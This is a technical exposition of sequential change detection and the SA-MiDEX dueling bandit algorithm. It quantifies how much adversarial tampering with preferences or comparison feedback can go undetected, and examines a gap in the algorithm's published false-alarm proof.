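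The tests so far look at the data once, after a fixed number of comparisons. An online learner has to keep checking so that it can detect tampering in time to act. Repeating a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate after every comparison doesn't work, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. If the run goes on long enough, a count from untampered feedback will stray more than any fixed number of standard deviations from its mean.

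Sequential detection therefore measures both kinds of error in numbers of comparisons. The false-alarm time γ is the average number of comparisons before an alarm when nobody has tampered. The delay is the average number of comparisons from the start of tampering to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both.

The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. For each result, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of that result's probability with tampering to its probability without tampering. If the score falls below zero, CUSUM resets it to zero, and if the score reaches a threshold h, CUSUM raises an alarm.

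For an even match and a suspected shift of 0.1, a win adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, to the score, and a loss subtracts 0.223. Two wins take the score to 0.365. A loss then lowers it to 0.142, and a second loss would make it negative, so the score resets to zero. With honest results, the score falls by about 0.02 per comparison on average and keeps returning to zero. With a shift of 0.1, it rises by an average of D, the divergence, which is about 0.02 per comparison. The reset prevents a long honest period from building up a large negative score that later tampering would have to cancel.

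The threshold has to be only about log γ. An honest score can climb from zero to h only through a run of luck, and the chance that any one climb succeeds is at most exp(−h). Since the score of a tampered pair rises by D per comparison, the delay is about

log γ / D

*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) credits Gary Lorden with proving in 1971 that the largest fraction by which any rule could shorten this delay shrinks to zero as γ grows. Lorden measured the worst-case delay over all times when the change might start and all results before it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same measure.

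If γ is one million, log γ is 13.8. A shift of 0.1 lasts about 690 comparisons before the alarm and adds 69 wins. A shift of 0.01 lasts about 69,000 comparisons and adds 690 wins. The smaller shift adds ten times as many wins because the delay grows with 1/e².

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The change is invisible in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it 60 observations after it happens, which was lucky because the average delay at that threshold is more than 200 observations. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM raises a false alarm at observation 112.

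CUSUM's optimality assumes that the altered results follow a fixed probability. An adversary who sees the score and falsifies individual results can gain much more without being detected. In the example with a suspected shift of 0.1, increases and decreases in the score cancel on average when the arm wins 55 percent of the time. The adversary can report wins at that rate and turn a win into a loss whenever the score is about to reach the threshold. CUSUM then never raises an alarm, yet over a million comparisons the arm gains about 50,000 wins, which would put a plain win count 100 standard deviations above its expected value without tampering. An adversary who can only shift preferences cannot do this, because the results remain random and will sometimes push the score over the threshold.

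Engineers who study falsified sensor readings call this a zero-alarm attack. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) compares detectors that use one measurement at a time with detectors, such as CUSUM, that also use past measurements. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) finds that, under zero-alarm attacks and for false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 percent, the upper bound on the lasting error is at least twice as large with a single-measurement test as with CUSUM. Using past measurements reduces the error an attacker can maintain but does not eliminate it.

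### An adversary who knows the false-alarm time

The classical delay formula assumes that the shift stays the same size as γ grows. It fails for very small shifts. With γ at one million and a shift of 0.001, it predicts a delay of 6.9 million comparisons, but CUSUM would raise a false alarm long before that.

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an adversary who knows γ and chooses the shift based on it. The paper models the data as Brownian motion, a continuous random process, instead of as separate results, and the adversary adds a steady drift μ to it. The detector knows μ and runs the CUSUM rule that is optimal against it, so any success the adversary has is not due to a badly tuned test.

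They call the adversary covert if the delay grows in proportion to γ. The detector then takes about as long to catch real tampering, up to a constant factor, as it takes to raise a false alarm. This happens exactly when μ√γ tends to a finite limit as γ grows:

- If μ√γ grows without bound, the delay is about (2/μ²) log(γμ²), which becomes a vanishing fraction of γ.
- If μ√γ tends to a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. For μ = 1/√γ, the fraction is 56 percent.
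- If μ√γ tends to zero, the delay approaches γ itself, so the tampering hardly affects when the alarm comes.

Staying covert is easy for an adversary who does almost nothing. Ramtin and colleagues therefore define damage as the drift multiplied by the delay. A large drift ends in an early alarm, and a tiny one does little even if it lasts for the whole false-alarm time. The most damaging drift lies in between, and their exact formulas for a CUSUM threshold h make it possible to find it:

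γ = (2/μ²)(exp(h) − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(exp(−h) + h − 1)

Solving the first equation for μ and multiplying by the delay gives

damage = √(2γ) · (exp(−h) + h − 1) / √(exp(h) − h − 1)

Apart from the factor √γ, this depends only on h. It is about 0.61√γ at h = 1, rises to a maximum of 0.77√γ at h = 2.15, and falls back to about 0.61√γ by h = 4. At the maximum, the drift is 3.3/√γ and the delay is 23 percent of γ.

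This agrees with the theorem of Ramtin and colleagues that the greatest damage is of order √γ and occurs when the drift is of order 1/√γ. In their worked case, μ = 1/√γ, the damage is 0.56√γ, about a quarter less than the maximum. They also plot damage for drifts of the form γ^(−δ), and the most damaging δ in their plots is at most ½ and approaches ½ as γ grows. The solution above matches this, with δ = 0.41 for a γ of one million and 0.46 for a trillion.

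Wins and losses in an even match have a standard deviation of ½, so a drift of μ corresponds to a shift in win probability of e = μ/2. The formulas then give these approximate values when γ is one million:

| Shift e | Average delay | Extra wins before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 450 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 21,700 | 217 |
| 0.003 | 119,000 | 357 |
| 0.00165 | 233,000 | 384 |
| 0.001 | 364,000 | 364 |
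| 0.0001 | 879,000 | 88 |

The delays for the two largest shifts are shorter than the classical estimates because a threshold of log γ is higher than necessary for this false-alarm time. The damage changes little with the shift near the maximum, so an adversary who knows γ only roughly can still do nearly the greatest possible damage. The most damaging shift brings the alarm forward from an average of one million comparisons to 233,000, but an operator who sees one alarm cannot be sure that tampering caused it.

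Separate observations are harder to analyze because the CUSUM score can overshoot the threshold. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that the corresponding formulas become exact as γ grows, provided that the overshoot shrinks to zero. The paper verifies this condition for normal and exponential data and extends the result to data with finitely many possible values. Wins and losses qualify because a small shift changes their probabilities by factors of 1 + 2e and 1 − 2e, which approach 1 as e shrinks. Here the adversary is covert when γ times the divergence tends to a finite limit. Since the divergence is about 2e², the shift can again be at most of order 1/√γ, and the greatest damage is of order √γ.

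If the operator sets γ close to the horizon T to avoid false alarms during most of the run, the undetected total is of order √T. The resulting regret depends on the kind of tampering. Suppose arms A and B are evenly matched, and a preference shift raises B's chance of beating A by e. Each comparison of A with B then adds e/2 to the regret against B, so the regret before the alarm is half the number of extra wins, or at most about 192 in the table.

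With feedback corruption, the same total counts false results, and each can affect many later choices, so a limit on undetected false results does not by itself limit regret. The attack on RUCB described earlier needed fewer than 1,000 flips in half a million rounds to make the learner settle on the worst arm, although a test using the honest win probabilities would soon have detected those flips.

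### When the learner chooses what to compare

In all these models, the kind of observation collected does not depend on earlier results. A dueling bandit learner, however, uses earlier results to choose which pair to compare next, and this changes the statistics in two ways.

First, the number of results for a pair now depends on what those results were. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes an algorithm that tries an arm twice and tries it a third time only if it got nothing from the first two. Arms with three results will therefore have done badly, even if nobody tampered with anything. The book deals with this by treating all the results for an arm as if they were written on a tape in advance, with the learner deciding only how far to read. A bound that holds at every point on the tape also holds wherever the learner stops, but it needs a wider margin. For a million rounds, the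 book's margin after 10,000 results is about 526 wins, more than ten standard deviations.

Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a 1998 theorem by Tze Leung Lai that extends CUSUM to results that depend on earlier ones. The delay is still about log γ divided by the rate of evidence, provided that evidence of a change accumulates at a steady positive rate per observation. A learner that compares the altered pair less and less often does not meet this condition. Lo and Bloch face a similar difficulty because each of their secret probes can depend on earlier observations. This makes the divergence hard to constrain directly, so they work with an upper bound on it.

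The second change matters more for regret. Only comparisons of the altered pair provide evidence of the tampering. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) shows that, for numerical rewards, the total divergence equals the divergence per result times the expected number of times the learner plays the altered arm. For comparisons, n in the square-root law is therefore the number of times the learner compares the altered pair, which can be far smaller than the number of rounds.

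If a learner compares a pair only 100 times in a million rounds, every test for a shift of 0.05 in that pair has α + β of at least about ½. For a pair compared in every round, the shift would have to be a hundred times smaller to be as hard to detect. If preferences shift in favor of an arm that the learner has stopped comparing, the learner gets no evidence of the shift. It can then miss a large gap for the rest of the run and incur regret proportional to the number of rounds.

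## How a cumulative-deviation test limits undetected damage

SA-MiDEX is a dueling bandit learner that tracks the cumulative deviation of every pair while it searches for the Borda winner. Akash and colleagues designed it for operators who do not know whether preferences will stay fixed. It starts by assuming that they will and checks this after every comparison. If the results for any pair stray too far from what would be expected from the opening rounds, it raises an alarm and switches permanently to a method built for changing preferences.

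The idea comes from work on numerical rewards. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) built the first learner of this kind in *The best of both worlds*, and Auer and Chiang (2016) improved its regret in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*. Hu et al. (2026) pursue a similar goal for pairwise comparisons in *Best-of-Three-Worlds Analysis for Dueling Bandits with Borda Winner*, which also covers feedback corruption.

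SA-MiDEX can compare more than two arms at once, but this section covers only pairs. Its guarantees apply when an oblivious adversary changes the preferences, so they bound regret measured on the changed preferences.

### Baseline, elimination and monitoring

SA-MiDEX first compares the arms in a fixed rotation. It treats "i against j" and "j against i" as separate ordered pairs, so there are K(K−1) of them, and it compares each one

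n₀ = 4⌈log(2K²T²/δ)⌉

times. The brackets mean rounding up, and δ is the failure probability that the analysis allows, which Akash and colleagues set to 1/T². With five arms and a horizon of 100 million rounds, n₀ is 312 and the rotation takes 6,240 rounds. Arm i's share of wins in the 312 comparisons is the baseline P̂(i,j), and the learner keeps this value for the rest of the run.

Next comes elimination. The learner starts with every arm as a candidate. In each round it takes the next candidate in turn and draws an opponent at random from all the other arms, including those it has already discarded. It needs random opponents to estimate Borda scores. After N such rounds for an arm, the learner gives the arm's estimated score a margin of

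√(20K log(2K²T/δ) / N)

on each side. It discards an arm for good when the top of that arm's range falls below the bottom of another candidate's range. This rule is cautious. In the five-arm example, an arm whose score is 0.125 below the best survives for about 1.5 million rounds of its own. Once a single candidate remains, the learner plays it against itself.

Following the elimination rule alone would end all comparisons between different arms, so the learner also makes monitoring comparisons, in which it ignores the rule and draws both arms at random. It makes one in round t with probability K log t / t, which is about 0.5 percent in round 10,000 and less than one in a million by round 100 million. Over the whole run, it makes about 660 monitoring comparisons.

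The test uses every result since the baseline, whether it came from elimination or monitoring. If arm i has won W of its n comparisons with arm j since then, the cumulative deviation is

D = |W − n·P̂(i,j)|

and the learner raises an alarm when

D > τ(√n + 1), where τ = √(8 log(K²T²/δ)).

In the example, τ is 24.8. If the baseline for a pair is 0.55, the expected number of wins over another 10,000 comparisons is 5,500, and the allowed deviation is 2,505. The learner therefore raises an alarm only if the count is below 2,995 or above 8,005. For an evenly matched pair, no sequence of results can trigger an alarm in the first 2,560 or so comparisons, because even an unbroken run of wins would deviate too little.

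### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose first that the learner knows the true win probability and, after each comparison, adds the difference between the result and that probability to a running total. The expected next addition is zero whatever has happened so far, so the total is a martingale. Martingales suit a learner that uses earlier results to choose its next pair, because they do not require the number of comparisons to be fixed in advance.

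Freedman's inequality limits how far a martingale strays. In the form given in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017), the probability that the total ever reaches x while its accumulated variance is at most v is no more than

exp(−x² / (2v + 2bx/3))

where b is the largest possible single step. Akash and colleagues use values that also cover comparisons of more than two arms, with a variance of at most 1 per comparison and steps of at most 3. Setting v = n, b = 3 and x = τ(√n + 1) makes the exponent

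τ²(√n + 1)² / (2n + 2τ(√n + 1)).

This exponent approaches τ²/2 for large n. It is lower for small n, but an alarm may be impossible in that range, because with steps of at most 3 the total cannot reach the threshold until n is about τ²/9. At that n the exponent is about τ²/8, and it rises as n grows. The definition of τ includes the 8 so that τ²/8 equals log(K²T²/δ).

For a given pair and a given n, the chance of deviating past the threshold in either direction is therefore at most 2δ/(K²T²). There are at most T values of n and fewer than K²/2 pairs of different arms in the paper's count, so the chance of any false alarm is at most δ/T, a bound of 10⁻²⁴ in the example.

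For two-arm comparisons, this threshold is higher than necessary. The number of wins in n comparisons has a standard deviation of at most √n/2, so the threshold allows a deviation of almost 50 standard deviations. For wins and losses, the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality gives the same guarantee as Freedman's inequality with τ at 6.2, a quarter of its value here.

### How large a shift the test must catch

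If preferences change after the baseline, the difference between the observed wins and the wins expected under the baseline has two parts. The chance part is the sum of the differences between each result and the probability of a win at the time. The shift is the sum of the differences between those probabilities and the baseline probabilities. The chance part is still a martingale because an adversary who changes preferences does not pick individual results.

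Akash and colleagues use this to prove their detection lemma. If the shift reaches three times the threshold, chance cancels more than one threshold's worth of it only with the tiny probability just calculated. Otherwise, the remaining deviation is at least twice the threshold, so the learner raises an alarm.

The lemma does not cover shifts between one and three thresholds, but the learner will catch most of those too. For two-arm comparisons, a shift 5 percent above the threshold exceeds it by about 2.5 standard deviations, so the learner misses it less than 1 percent of the time. One threshold is therefore a realistic estimate of how far an adversary can shift a pair's results without detection. For a pair compared a million times in the example, one threshold is about 24,800 wins.

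The lemma measures the shift from the baseline estimate, which may differ from the preferences that held when the run began.

### Adding up the pairs

An adversary can shift every pair at once. If the learner compares pair p a total of n_p times, the hidden deviations add up to about τ times the sum of the √n_p. The n_p add up to at most T, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of their square roots:

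sum of √n_p ≤ √(number of pairs × sum of n_p) ≤ √(K² × T) = K√T.

The hidden total is therefore at most about τK√T. Since τ grows as √(log KT), this is of order K√(T log KT), which is the pre-alarm term in Akash and colleagues' regret bound.

The total is largest when the learner spreads its comparisons evenly. In the example, an attacker can hide about 49,600 wins in each of 25 table entries with 4 million comparisons each, or 1.24 million in total. If all 100 million comparisons were of a single pair, the attacker could hide only 248,000. Counting K² entries slightly overstates the total because arms paired with themselves have a known probability of one half. With the comparisons spread evenly over the 20 pairs of different arms, the attacker can hide 1.11 million.

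| Horizon T | Baseline results per ordered pair | τ | Hidden total, τK√T | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 240 | 21.6 | 108,000 | 10.8% |
| 100 million | 312 | 24.8 | 1.24 million | 1.2% |
| 10 billion | 388 | 27.6 | 13.8 million | 0.14% |

The total manipulation that can go undetected grows with the horizon T, but as a fraction of the rounds it shrinks by almost a factor of ten each time T grows a hundredfold. An adversary limited to this total could not cause regret that grows in proportion to T.

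### When the total limits regret

The total counts hidden wins, so it can limit regret only if two conditions hold. The baseline must be accurate and come from untampered results, because the test measures deviations from it. The learner must also observe the changes that do harm, which it cannot do for a pair it has stopped comparing. Akash and colleagues bound the regret before an alarm by a constant times the sum of the thresholds, but they do not separately prove that either condition holds.

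Even if both do, the total covers only harm from tampering, and SA-MiDEX can have linear regret without any tampering. Suppose two of the five arms are equally good, each beats the other three 80 percent of the time, and those three are evenly matched. The learner soon discards the three weaker arms but can never discard either of the tied ones. While both remain, it keeps drawing random opponents, and on average three out of four are weaker arms. This adds about 0.14 in Borda regret per round, or 14 million over the run, more than ten times the hidden total. A near tie has the same effect, because in 100 million rounds the elimination rule cannot separate two arms whose scores differ by less than about 0.02.

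For feedback corruption, the test instead limits the net number of false wins, so false wins and false losses that cancel do not count toward the limit. An intruder who chooses individual results can hold the reported count just below the threshold, but cannot push it higher without triggering an alarm.

With an exact, untampered baseline, this limit would protect the best arm from elimination. After n comparisons of each pair in the example, undetected false reports can raise one arm's score by about 24.8/√n and lower another's by the same amount. This moves the two scores apart by about 50/√n, less than the 77/√n difference that the elimination rule requires. The intruder could still delay the elimination of inferior arms, which would take at most about 2.7 times as many comparisons as without tampering.

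### How baseline error accumulates

SA-MiDEX's baseline is far from exact. For an even match, a win rate estimated from 312 results has a standard error of ½/√312, or 0.028. The learner multiplies the baseline by n to get the expected number of wins, so it also multiplies the error by n. If the baseline is off by e₀, the expected count drifts away from honest results by n·e₀, while the threshold grows only as √n. The drift overtakes the threshold once

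n > (τ/e₀)²,

ignoring the small extra term in the threshold. For a baseline that is off by one standard error, this happens near 770,000 comparisons.

The table shows one evenly matched pair whose true preferences never change. The drift is calculated for a baseline that is off by one standard error. The last column gives the approximate chance that the deviation exceeds the threshold at that point, using the normal approximation.

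| Comparisons since the baseline | Detection threshold | Drift | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,505 | 283 | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 7,870 | 2,830 | 0.6% |
| 770,000 | 21,800 | 21,800 | 32% |
| 1 million | 24,800 | 28,300 | 38% |
| 10 million | 78,500 | 283,000 | 78% |

Akash and colleagues state that with fixed preferences the learner raises an alarm with probability at most δ/2. In their proof, they split the deviation into chance and n·e₀, as here, and derive that the second part becomes a problem once n exceeds a quantity of order log² T. They then conclude that "for n ≤ T and sufficiently large T" the learner does not exceed the threshold. This does not follow, because n can be as large as T, which is much larger than log² T. The published journal version contains the same step.

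Both τ² and n₀ grow as log T, so the crossing point grows only as log² T. Lengthening the horizon from one million to 10 billion moves the crossing point from about 450,000 comparisons to about 1.2 million.

The proof also takes e₀ to be of order 1/√(log T), which is the typical error, but a guarantee that fails only with probability of order 1/T² has to allow for much larger errors. The paper's accuracy lemma gives an error of order √(log T/n₀), which stays constant as T grows because n₀ is of order log T. For two-arm comparisons in the example, the corresponding bound is 0.26. An error that large is extremely unlikely, but it falls within the claimed guarantee and would overtake the threshold after fewer than 10,000 comparisons.

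False alarms are a serious flaw because the learner's cautious elimination rule makes it compare a pair hundreds of thousands of times. Suppose one of the five arms beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, and the others are evenly matched. The best arm's Borda score is 0.6 and the others' is 0.475. To separate them, the learner needs about 1.5 million rounds per arm, or 379,000 comparisons for each ordered pair. By then, the test has about a 15 percent chance of having raised a false alarm on any given one of the 20 ordered pairs, and about a 96 percent chance of having raised at least one overall. If the learner pooled the two orders of each pair, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be about 80 percent.

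In this example, the learner will almost certainly abandon its assumption of fixed preferences even though nobody has manipulated them. It then switches permanently to a mode whose regret bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of logarithmically. Even with a horizon of 10¹⁶ rounds, the chance of a false alarm would be about 60 percent.

The same error can also hide tampering. If the baseline puts an arm's win probability 0.028 too high, an adversary can raise the true probability by 0.028 and produce no deviation on average. Over a million comparisons, this hides 28,300 added wins on top of the 24,800 that the threshold allows. An adaptive adversary who has seen the opening results and knows the original preferences can tell in which direction the baseline is off, but an oblivious one can't.

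Lowering the threshold makes the conflict worse. Setting τ to 6.2, which is enough for two-arm comparisons with a known win probability, would reduce the hidden total from 1.24 million to 310,000, but the typical drift would exceed the threshold after only 48,000 comparisons.

### The trade-off for a fixed baseline

The size of the threshold that a fixed baseline needs follows from adding two variances. For an even match, chance in the later results contributes n/4. The baseline has a variance of 1/(4n₀), which multiplying by n turns into n²/(4n₀). The standard deviation of D before taking the absolute value is therefore

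½ √(n + n²/n₀).

While n is much smaller than n₀, this is close to √n/2, the value it would have if the learner knew the true probability. Once n is much larger than n₀, it is close to n/(2√n₀). A threshold that avoids false alarms has to grow at the same rate, so an adversary can hide a deviation of order n/√n₀. If the baseline n₀ is of order log T and the pair is compared in most rounds, the hidden deviation is of order T/√(log T), which is nearly linear in the horizon T.

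The next table gives the threshold needed after a million comparisons to keep honest results five standard deviations away from an alarm.

| Results in the baseline | Threshold needed after 1 million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 312 | 142,000 |
| 10,000 | 25,100 |
| 100,000 | 8,300 |
| 1 million | 3,500 |
| Exact win probability known | 2,500 |

SA-MiDEX's threshold of 24,800 would thus suit a baseline of about 10,000 results, roughly 30 times as many as SA-MiDEX collects. Statisticians who test against an initial sample often set the monitoring period in proportion to the sample's size. In one set of simulations, *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring* (2019) uses 200 or 400 initial results and a monitoring period four times as long. In the example with the 60 percent favorite, SA-MiDEX monitors each pair for more than 1,200 times the length of the baseline.

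Another remedy is to subtract an allowance for baseline error from every result. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) estimates an arm's mean from an initial sample of n₀ results, and its false-alarm analysis assumes that the estimate is off by less than a tolerance ε. Subtracting ε controls false alarms, but a lasting shift smaller than ε can go unnoticed and add up to as much as εn over n results. Since ε must be at least of order 1/√n₀, the trade-off is the same.

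Collecting a longer baseline adds regret, because the rotation plays every arm equally often. Ignoring constants and the number of arms, a baseline of n₀ results adds regret of order n₀ and allows undetected damage of order T/√n₀. Both are of order T^(2/3) when n₀ is T^(2/3), so a fixed baseline chosen this way cannot bring the undetected total down to √T. This would be tolerable for adversarial Borda regret, because no learner can do better than T^(2/3). But when preferences are fixed, SA-MiDEX is supposed to have logarithmic regret, and with this baseline it no longer would. With a horizon of 100 million, the baseline would need about 215,000 results per ordered pair, and the rotation would take 4.3 million rounds.

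### Baselines that grow with the data

The learner can keep improving its baseline after the opening rounds, for example by recalculating it whenever the number of results for a pair doubles. It then never tests more new results than the baseline contains, so n²/n₀ never exceeds n. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore at most √(n/2), only 41 percent more than with a known win probability, and a threshold of order √n is enough to prevent false alarms. After a million results for an even match, the latest baseline would contain about 639,000 of them, and the expected count would typically be off by fewer than 400 wins, compared with 28,300 for the frozen baseline.

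A shift too small to trigger an alarm becomes part of the next baseline the test uses for comparison, and the adversary can then add another. This is partly desirable when the preferences themselves have shifted, because regret depends on the new preferences and the learner's estimates should follow them. But when the adversary has corrupted the feedback, the new baseline includes false results, which is the same weakness that tampering during the opening rotation exploits.

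*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) uses a reference that moves with the data. Its algorithm, Monitored Dueling Bandits, keeps a window of results for each pair and raises an alarm when the difference within the window exceeds a threshold. It fills the windows by regularly comparing all pairs in rotation. Old baseline errors cannot build up because old results leave the window. But a sufficiently slow shift never produces a large difference within one window, however large the total shift becomes.

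The two learners for numerical rewards avoid the problem by making the length of the baseline depend on the size of the gap they have to detect. In Bubeck and Slivkins's two-arm version, the learner picks arms at random until their estimated means differ by 24C/√t after t rounds, where C is of order log T, so a smaller gap means longer exploration. The learner then mostly plays the better arm and keeps updating both estimates. It raises an alarm if the difference falls below one third or rises above five thirds of the gap it found when exploration ended. It also checks the inferior arm's two running estimates against each other, with a tolerance matched to the length of exploration.

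Auer and Chiang's algorithm freezes its estimate of an arm's mean only when it discards the arm. By then, it has played the arm often enough that, with high probability, the estimate is accurate to within 1/120 of the estimated gap. Later tests check for an excess reward of about a tenth of the gap per expected play, so error in the frozen estimate can use up only about a twelfth of that tolerance. The tests also restart their counts in each phase, which keeps this error from accumulating over the whole run.

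A cumulative-deviation test allows a deviation to grow in proportion to the number of plays, as long as the rate is well below the gap. A discarded arm that improves by a tenth of its gap is still clearly worse than the best arm, so the learner loses nothing by leaving it out. A single test is unreliable because each phase contains few plays of the discarded arm. It wrongly flags an unmanipulated arm in up to 21 percent of phases and misses a harmful change in up to 4 percent of cases. The learner therefore switches modes only after about 15 log(T/δ) detections for the same arm.

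SA-MiDEX follows the overall plan of Auer and Chiang but freezes its baseline before elimination begins, when it has no information about the gaps. Testing a pair over n comparisons requires a baseline accurate to about τ/√n. The elimination rule needs similar accuracy at the same point, so a baseline good enough for the whole elimination phase would already show which arm is best.

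## What happens after an alarm

After an alarm, SA-MiDEX switches to EXP3, which assumes nothing about how preferences behave. The learner discards its scores and list of candidate arms and uses EXP3 for the rest of the run, even if the alarm was false.

### Exponential weights for Borda scores

EXP3 is a standard method for numerical rewards. Saha and colleagues adapted it to comparisons under the name Dueling-EXP3, and SA-MiDEX uses essentially the same version. The learner keeps a running total S(i) of estimated scores for each arm i, and draws arm i with probability

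q(i) = (1 − γ) · exp(η S(i)) / [sum over all arms j of exp(η S(j))] + γ/K.

The learning rate η sets how strongly the learner favors arms with high totals. The second term is forced exploration, which gives every arm a probability of at least γ/K. With five arms and a horizon of 100 million rounds, η is about 0.0000037 and γ about 0.0043. Before forced exploration is added, an arm whose total is a million points higher than another's has about 42 times its weight.

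In each round, the learner draws two arms x and y independently from these probabilities. If x wins, the learner adds

1 / (K · q(x) · q(y))

to the total for x. If x loses, no total changes. Dividing by the probability of drawing the pair makes up for how rarely the learner sees it.

This estimate is unbiased. The learner draws i first and j second with probability q(i)q(j), and i then wins with probability P_t(i,j). Multiplying these probabilities by the amount added gives an expected addition to S(i) of P_t(i,j)/K from this pair. Summing over all K arms j, including i itself, gives i's average probability of winning. Including i itself multiplies every difference between Borda scores by (K−1)/K, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The calculation uses only the current round's preferences, so it holds however they change between rounds.

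But a single estimate is very noisy. Suppose the learner draws one of five arms 90 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent of the time. A win by the frequently drawn arm over any other adds 8.9 points, while a win by one rarely drawn arm over another adds 320.

Up to constants, the regret bound has three parts:

(log K)/η + ηTK/γ + γT.

The first part comes from learning slowly, the second from noise and the third from forced exploration. With numerical rewards, the noise term is only ηTK, so the learner needs little forced exploration and can keep its regret near √(TK log K). With comparisons, the estimate also divides by the opponent's probability, which can be as low as γ/K, so less forced exploration means more noise. The best choice is γ = √(ηK), which makes all three parts of order (K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Saha and colleagues prove a bound of six times this amount, or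 2.6 million in the five-arm example.

The learner could also separate exploring from choosing. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026) have the learner compare a uniformly random pair in a fixed share of rounds and estimate scores only from those rounds. This avoids dividing by small, changing probabilities, but regret still grows as T^(2/3).

### Why Borda regret grows as T^(2/3)

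To prove that no learner can avoid this rate, Saha and colleagues use an example in which half of the arms are good and half are bad. Arms in the same half are evenly matched, and a good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9. The Borda scores are about 0.7 for the good arms and 0.3 for the bad ones. One good arm, chosen at random, is slightly better than the others and beats each bad arm with probability 0.9 + ε.

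To find the best arm, the learner has to compare good arms with bad ones, because a comparison between two good arms is a fair coin flip whichever of them is better. Each comparison of a good arm with a bad one adds about 0.2 to the regret. Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² such comparisons for each good arm, so finding the best one adds on the order of K/ε² to the regret. A learner that makes too few of these comparisons will probably settle on the wrong arm and lose on the order of ε per round, or εT in total.

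The adversary sets ε to about (K/T)^(1/3), so that both options lead to regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). For ten arms and 100 million rounds, ε is about 0.005.

The T^(2/3) rate in this example comes from the difficulty of finding a Borda winner whose lead may be tiny, not from tampering, since the preferences never change. If the lead stays fixed as the run gets longer, a learner for stationary preferences can still achieve logarithmic regret. The argument needs at least three arms, because with only two, the informative comparison is between the two contenders, and each such comparison adds only half the gap between them to the regret.

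Tsuchiya and colleagues show that regret grows with T at the same rate when the pair shown to a user also affects what happens next. In their model, each of the T episodes has H steps, and the state, such as the user's current context, can take S values. If the learner knows how its choices affect the next state, the best achievable regret is of order (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In their hardest case, which extends the same idea, the comparisons that reveal the Borda winner also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode.

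### SA-MiDEX's stated total

Akash and colleagues bound SA-MiDEX's regret under changing preferences by adding three terms. They can add the regret before and after the switch because the best arm for the whole run does no better in either period than that period's best arm. The last column uses the explicit constants for five arms and 100 million rounds.

| Source of regret | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
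| Baseline rotation | K² log(KT) | 6,240 |
| Undetected deviation before the alarm | K√(T log(KT)) | 1.24 million |
| EXP3 after the switch | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) (log K)^(1/3) | 2.6 million |

The theorem omits the first part because the second exceeds it once T is at least K². The second part covers only deviations that the learner observes, so the stated total may not hold when preferences change for pairs the learner no longer compares.

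For short runs the second part is larger than the third, and for long runs it is smaller. Setting them equal and solving for T gives

T = K⁴ log³(KT) / log² K.

Akash and colleagues give the crossover as K⁴/log² K, which leaves out a factor of log³(KT) that is in the thousands or more. T appears on both sides of the equation, so the last column below gives numerical solutions.

| Arms | Crossover as stated | Crossover with all logarithms |
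|---|---|---|
| 5 | 241 | 860,000 |
| 10 | 1,890 | 12 million |
| 100 | 4.7 million | 130 billion |

These figures ignore constant factors. Including the constants used above lowers the crossover for five arms to about 450,000 rounds. With a hundred arms, undetected deviation remains the larger part of the bound for any run length most operators would consider.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

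An adversary may want to trigger the alarm rather than avoid it. Suppose an intruder can dictate every reported result for one ordered pair, starting just after the baseline rotation. To make the count deviate as fast as possible, the intruder always reports the less likely outcome. If the baseline gives the likelier outcome a probability of m, each report adds m to the cumulative deviation. The alarm goes off when

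mn > τ(√n + 1).

This is a quadratic inequality in √n, and the two sides are equal at

√n = [τ + √(τ² + 4mτ)] / (2m).

In the five-arm example, τ is 24.8. Some of the dictated results would have occurred anyway, so fewer are false, about mn if the baseline is accurate. All five arms are still candidates at this stage, and the learner compares each ordered pair about once every 20 rounds.

| Baseline for the pair | Results to dictate | False results among them | Rounds this takes |
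|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 664 | 664 | 13,300 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 1,023 | 818 | 20,500 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 1,791 | 1,075 | 35,800 |
| 0.5 | 2,560 | 1,280 | 51,200 |

The intruder therefore has to control between about 660 and 2,600 results out of 100 million. With a horizon of 10 billion, the range rises only to 817–3,160. An intruder who waits needs more false results, because the threshold grows with the number of comparisons. If the match is even and the baseline is accurate, triggering the alarm after a million honest results would take about 25,000 false ones.

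An adversary that changes preferences can do the same by making one arm of the pair win every time for a while and then restoring the original preferences. It can plan this in advance because it knows when the baseline rotation ends.

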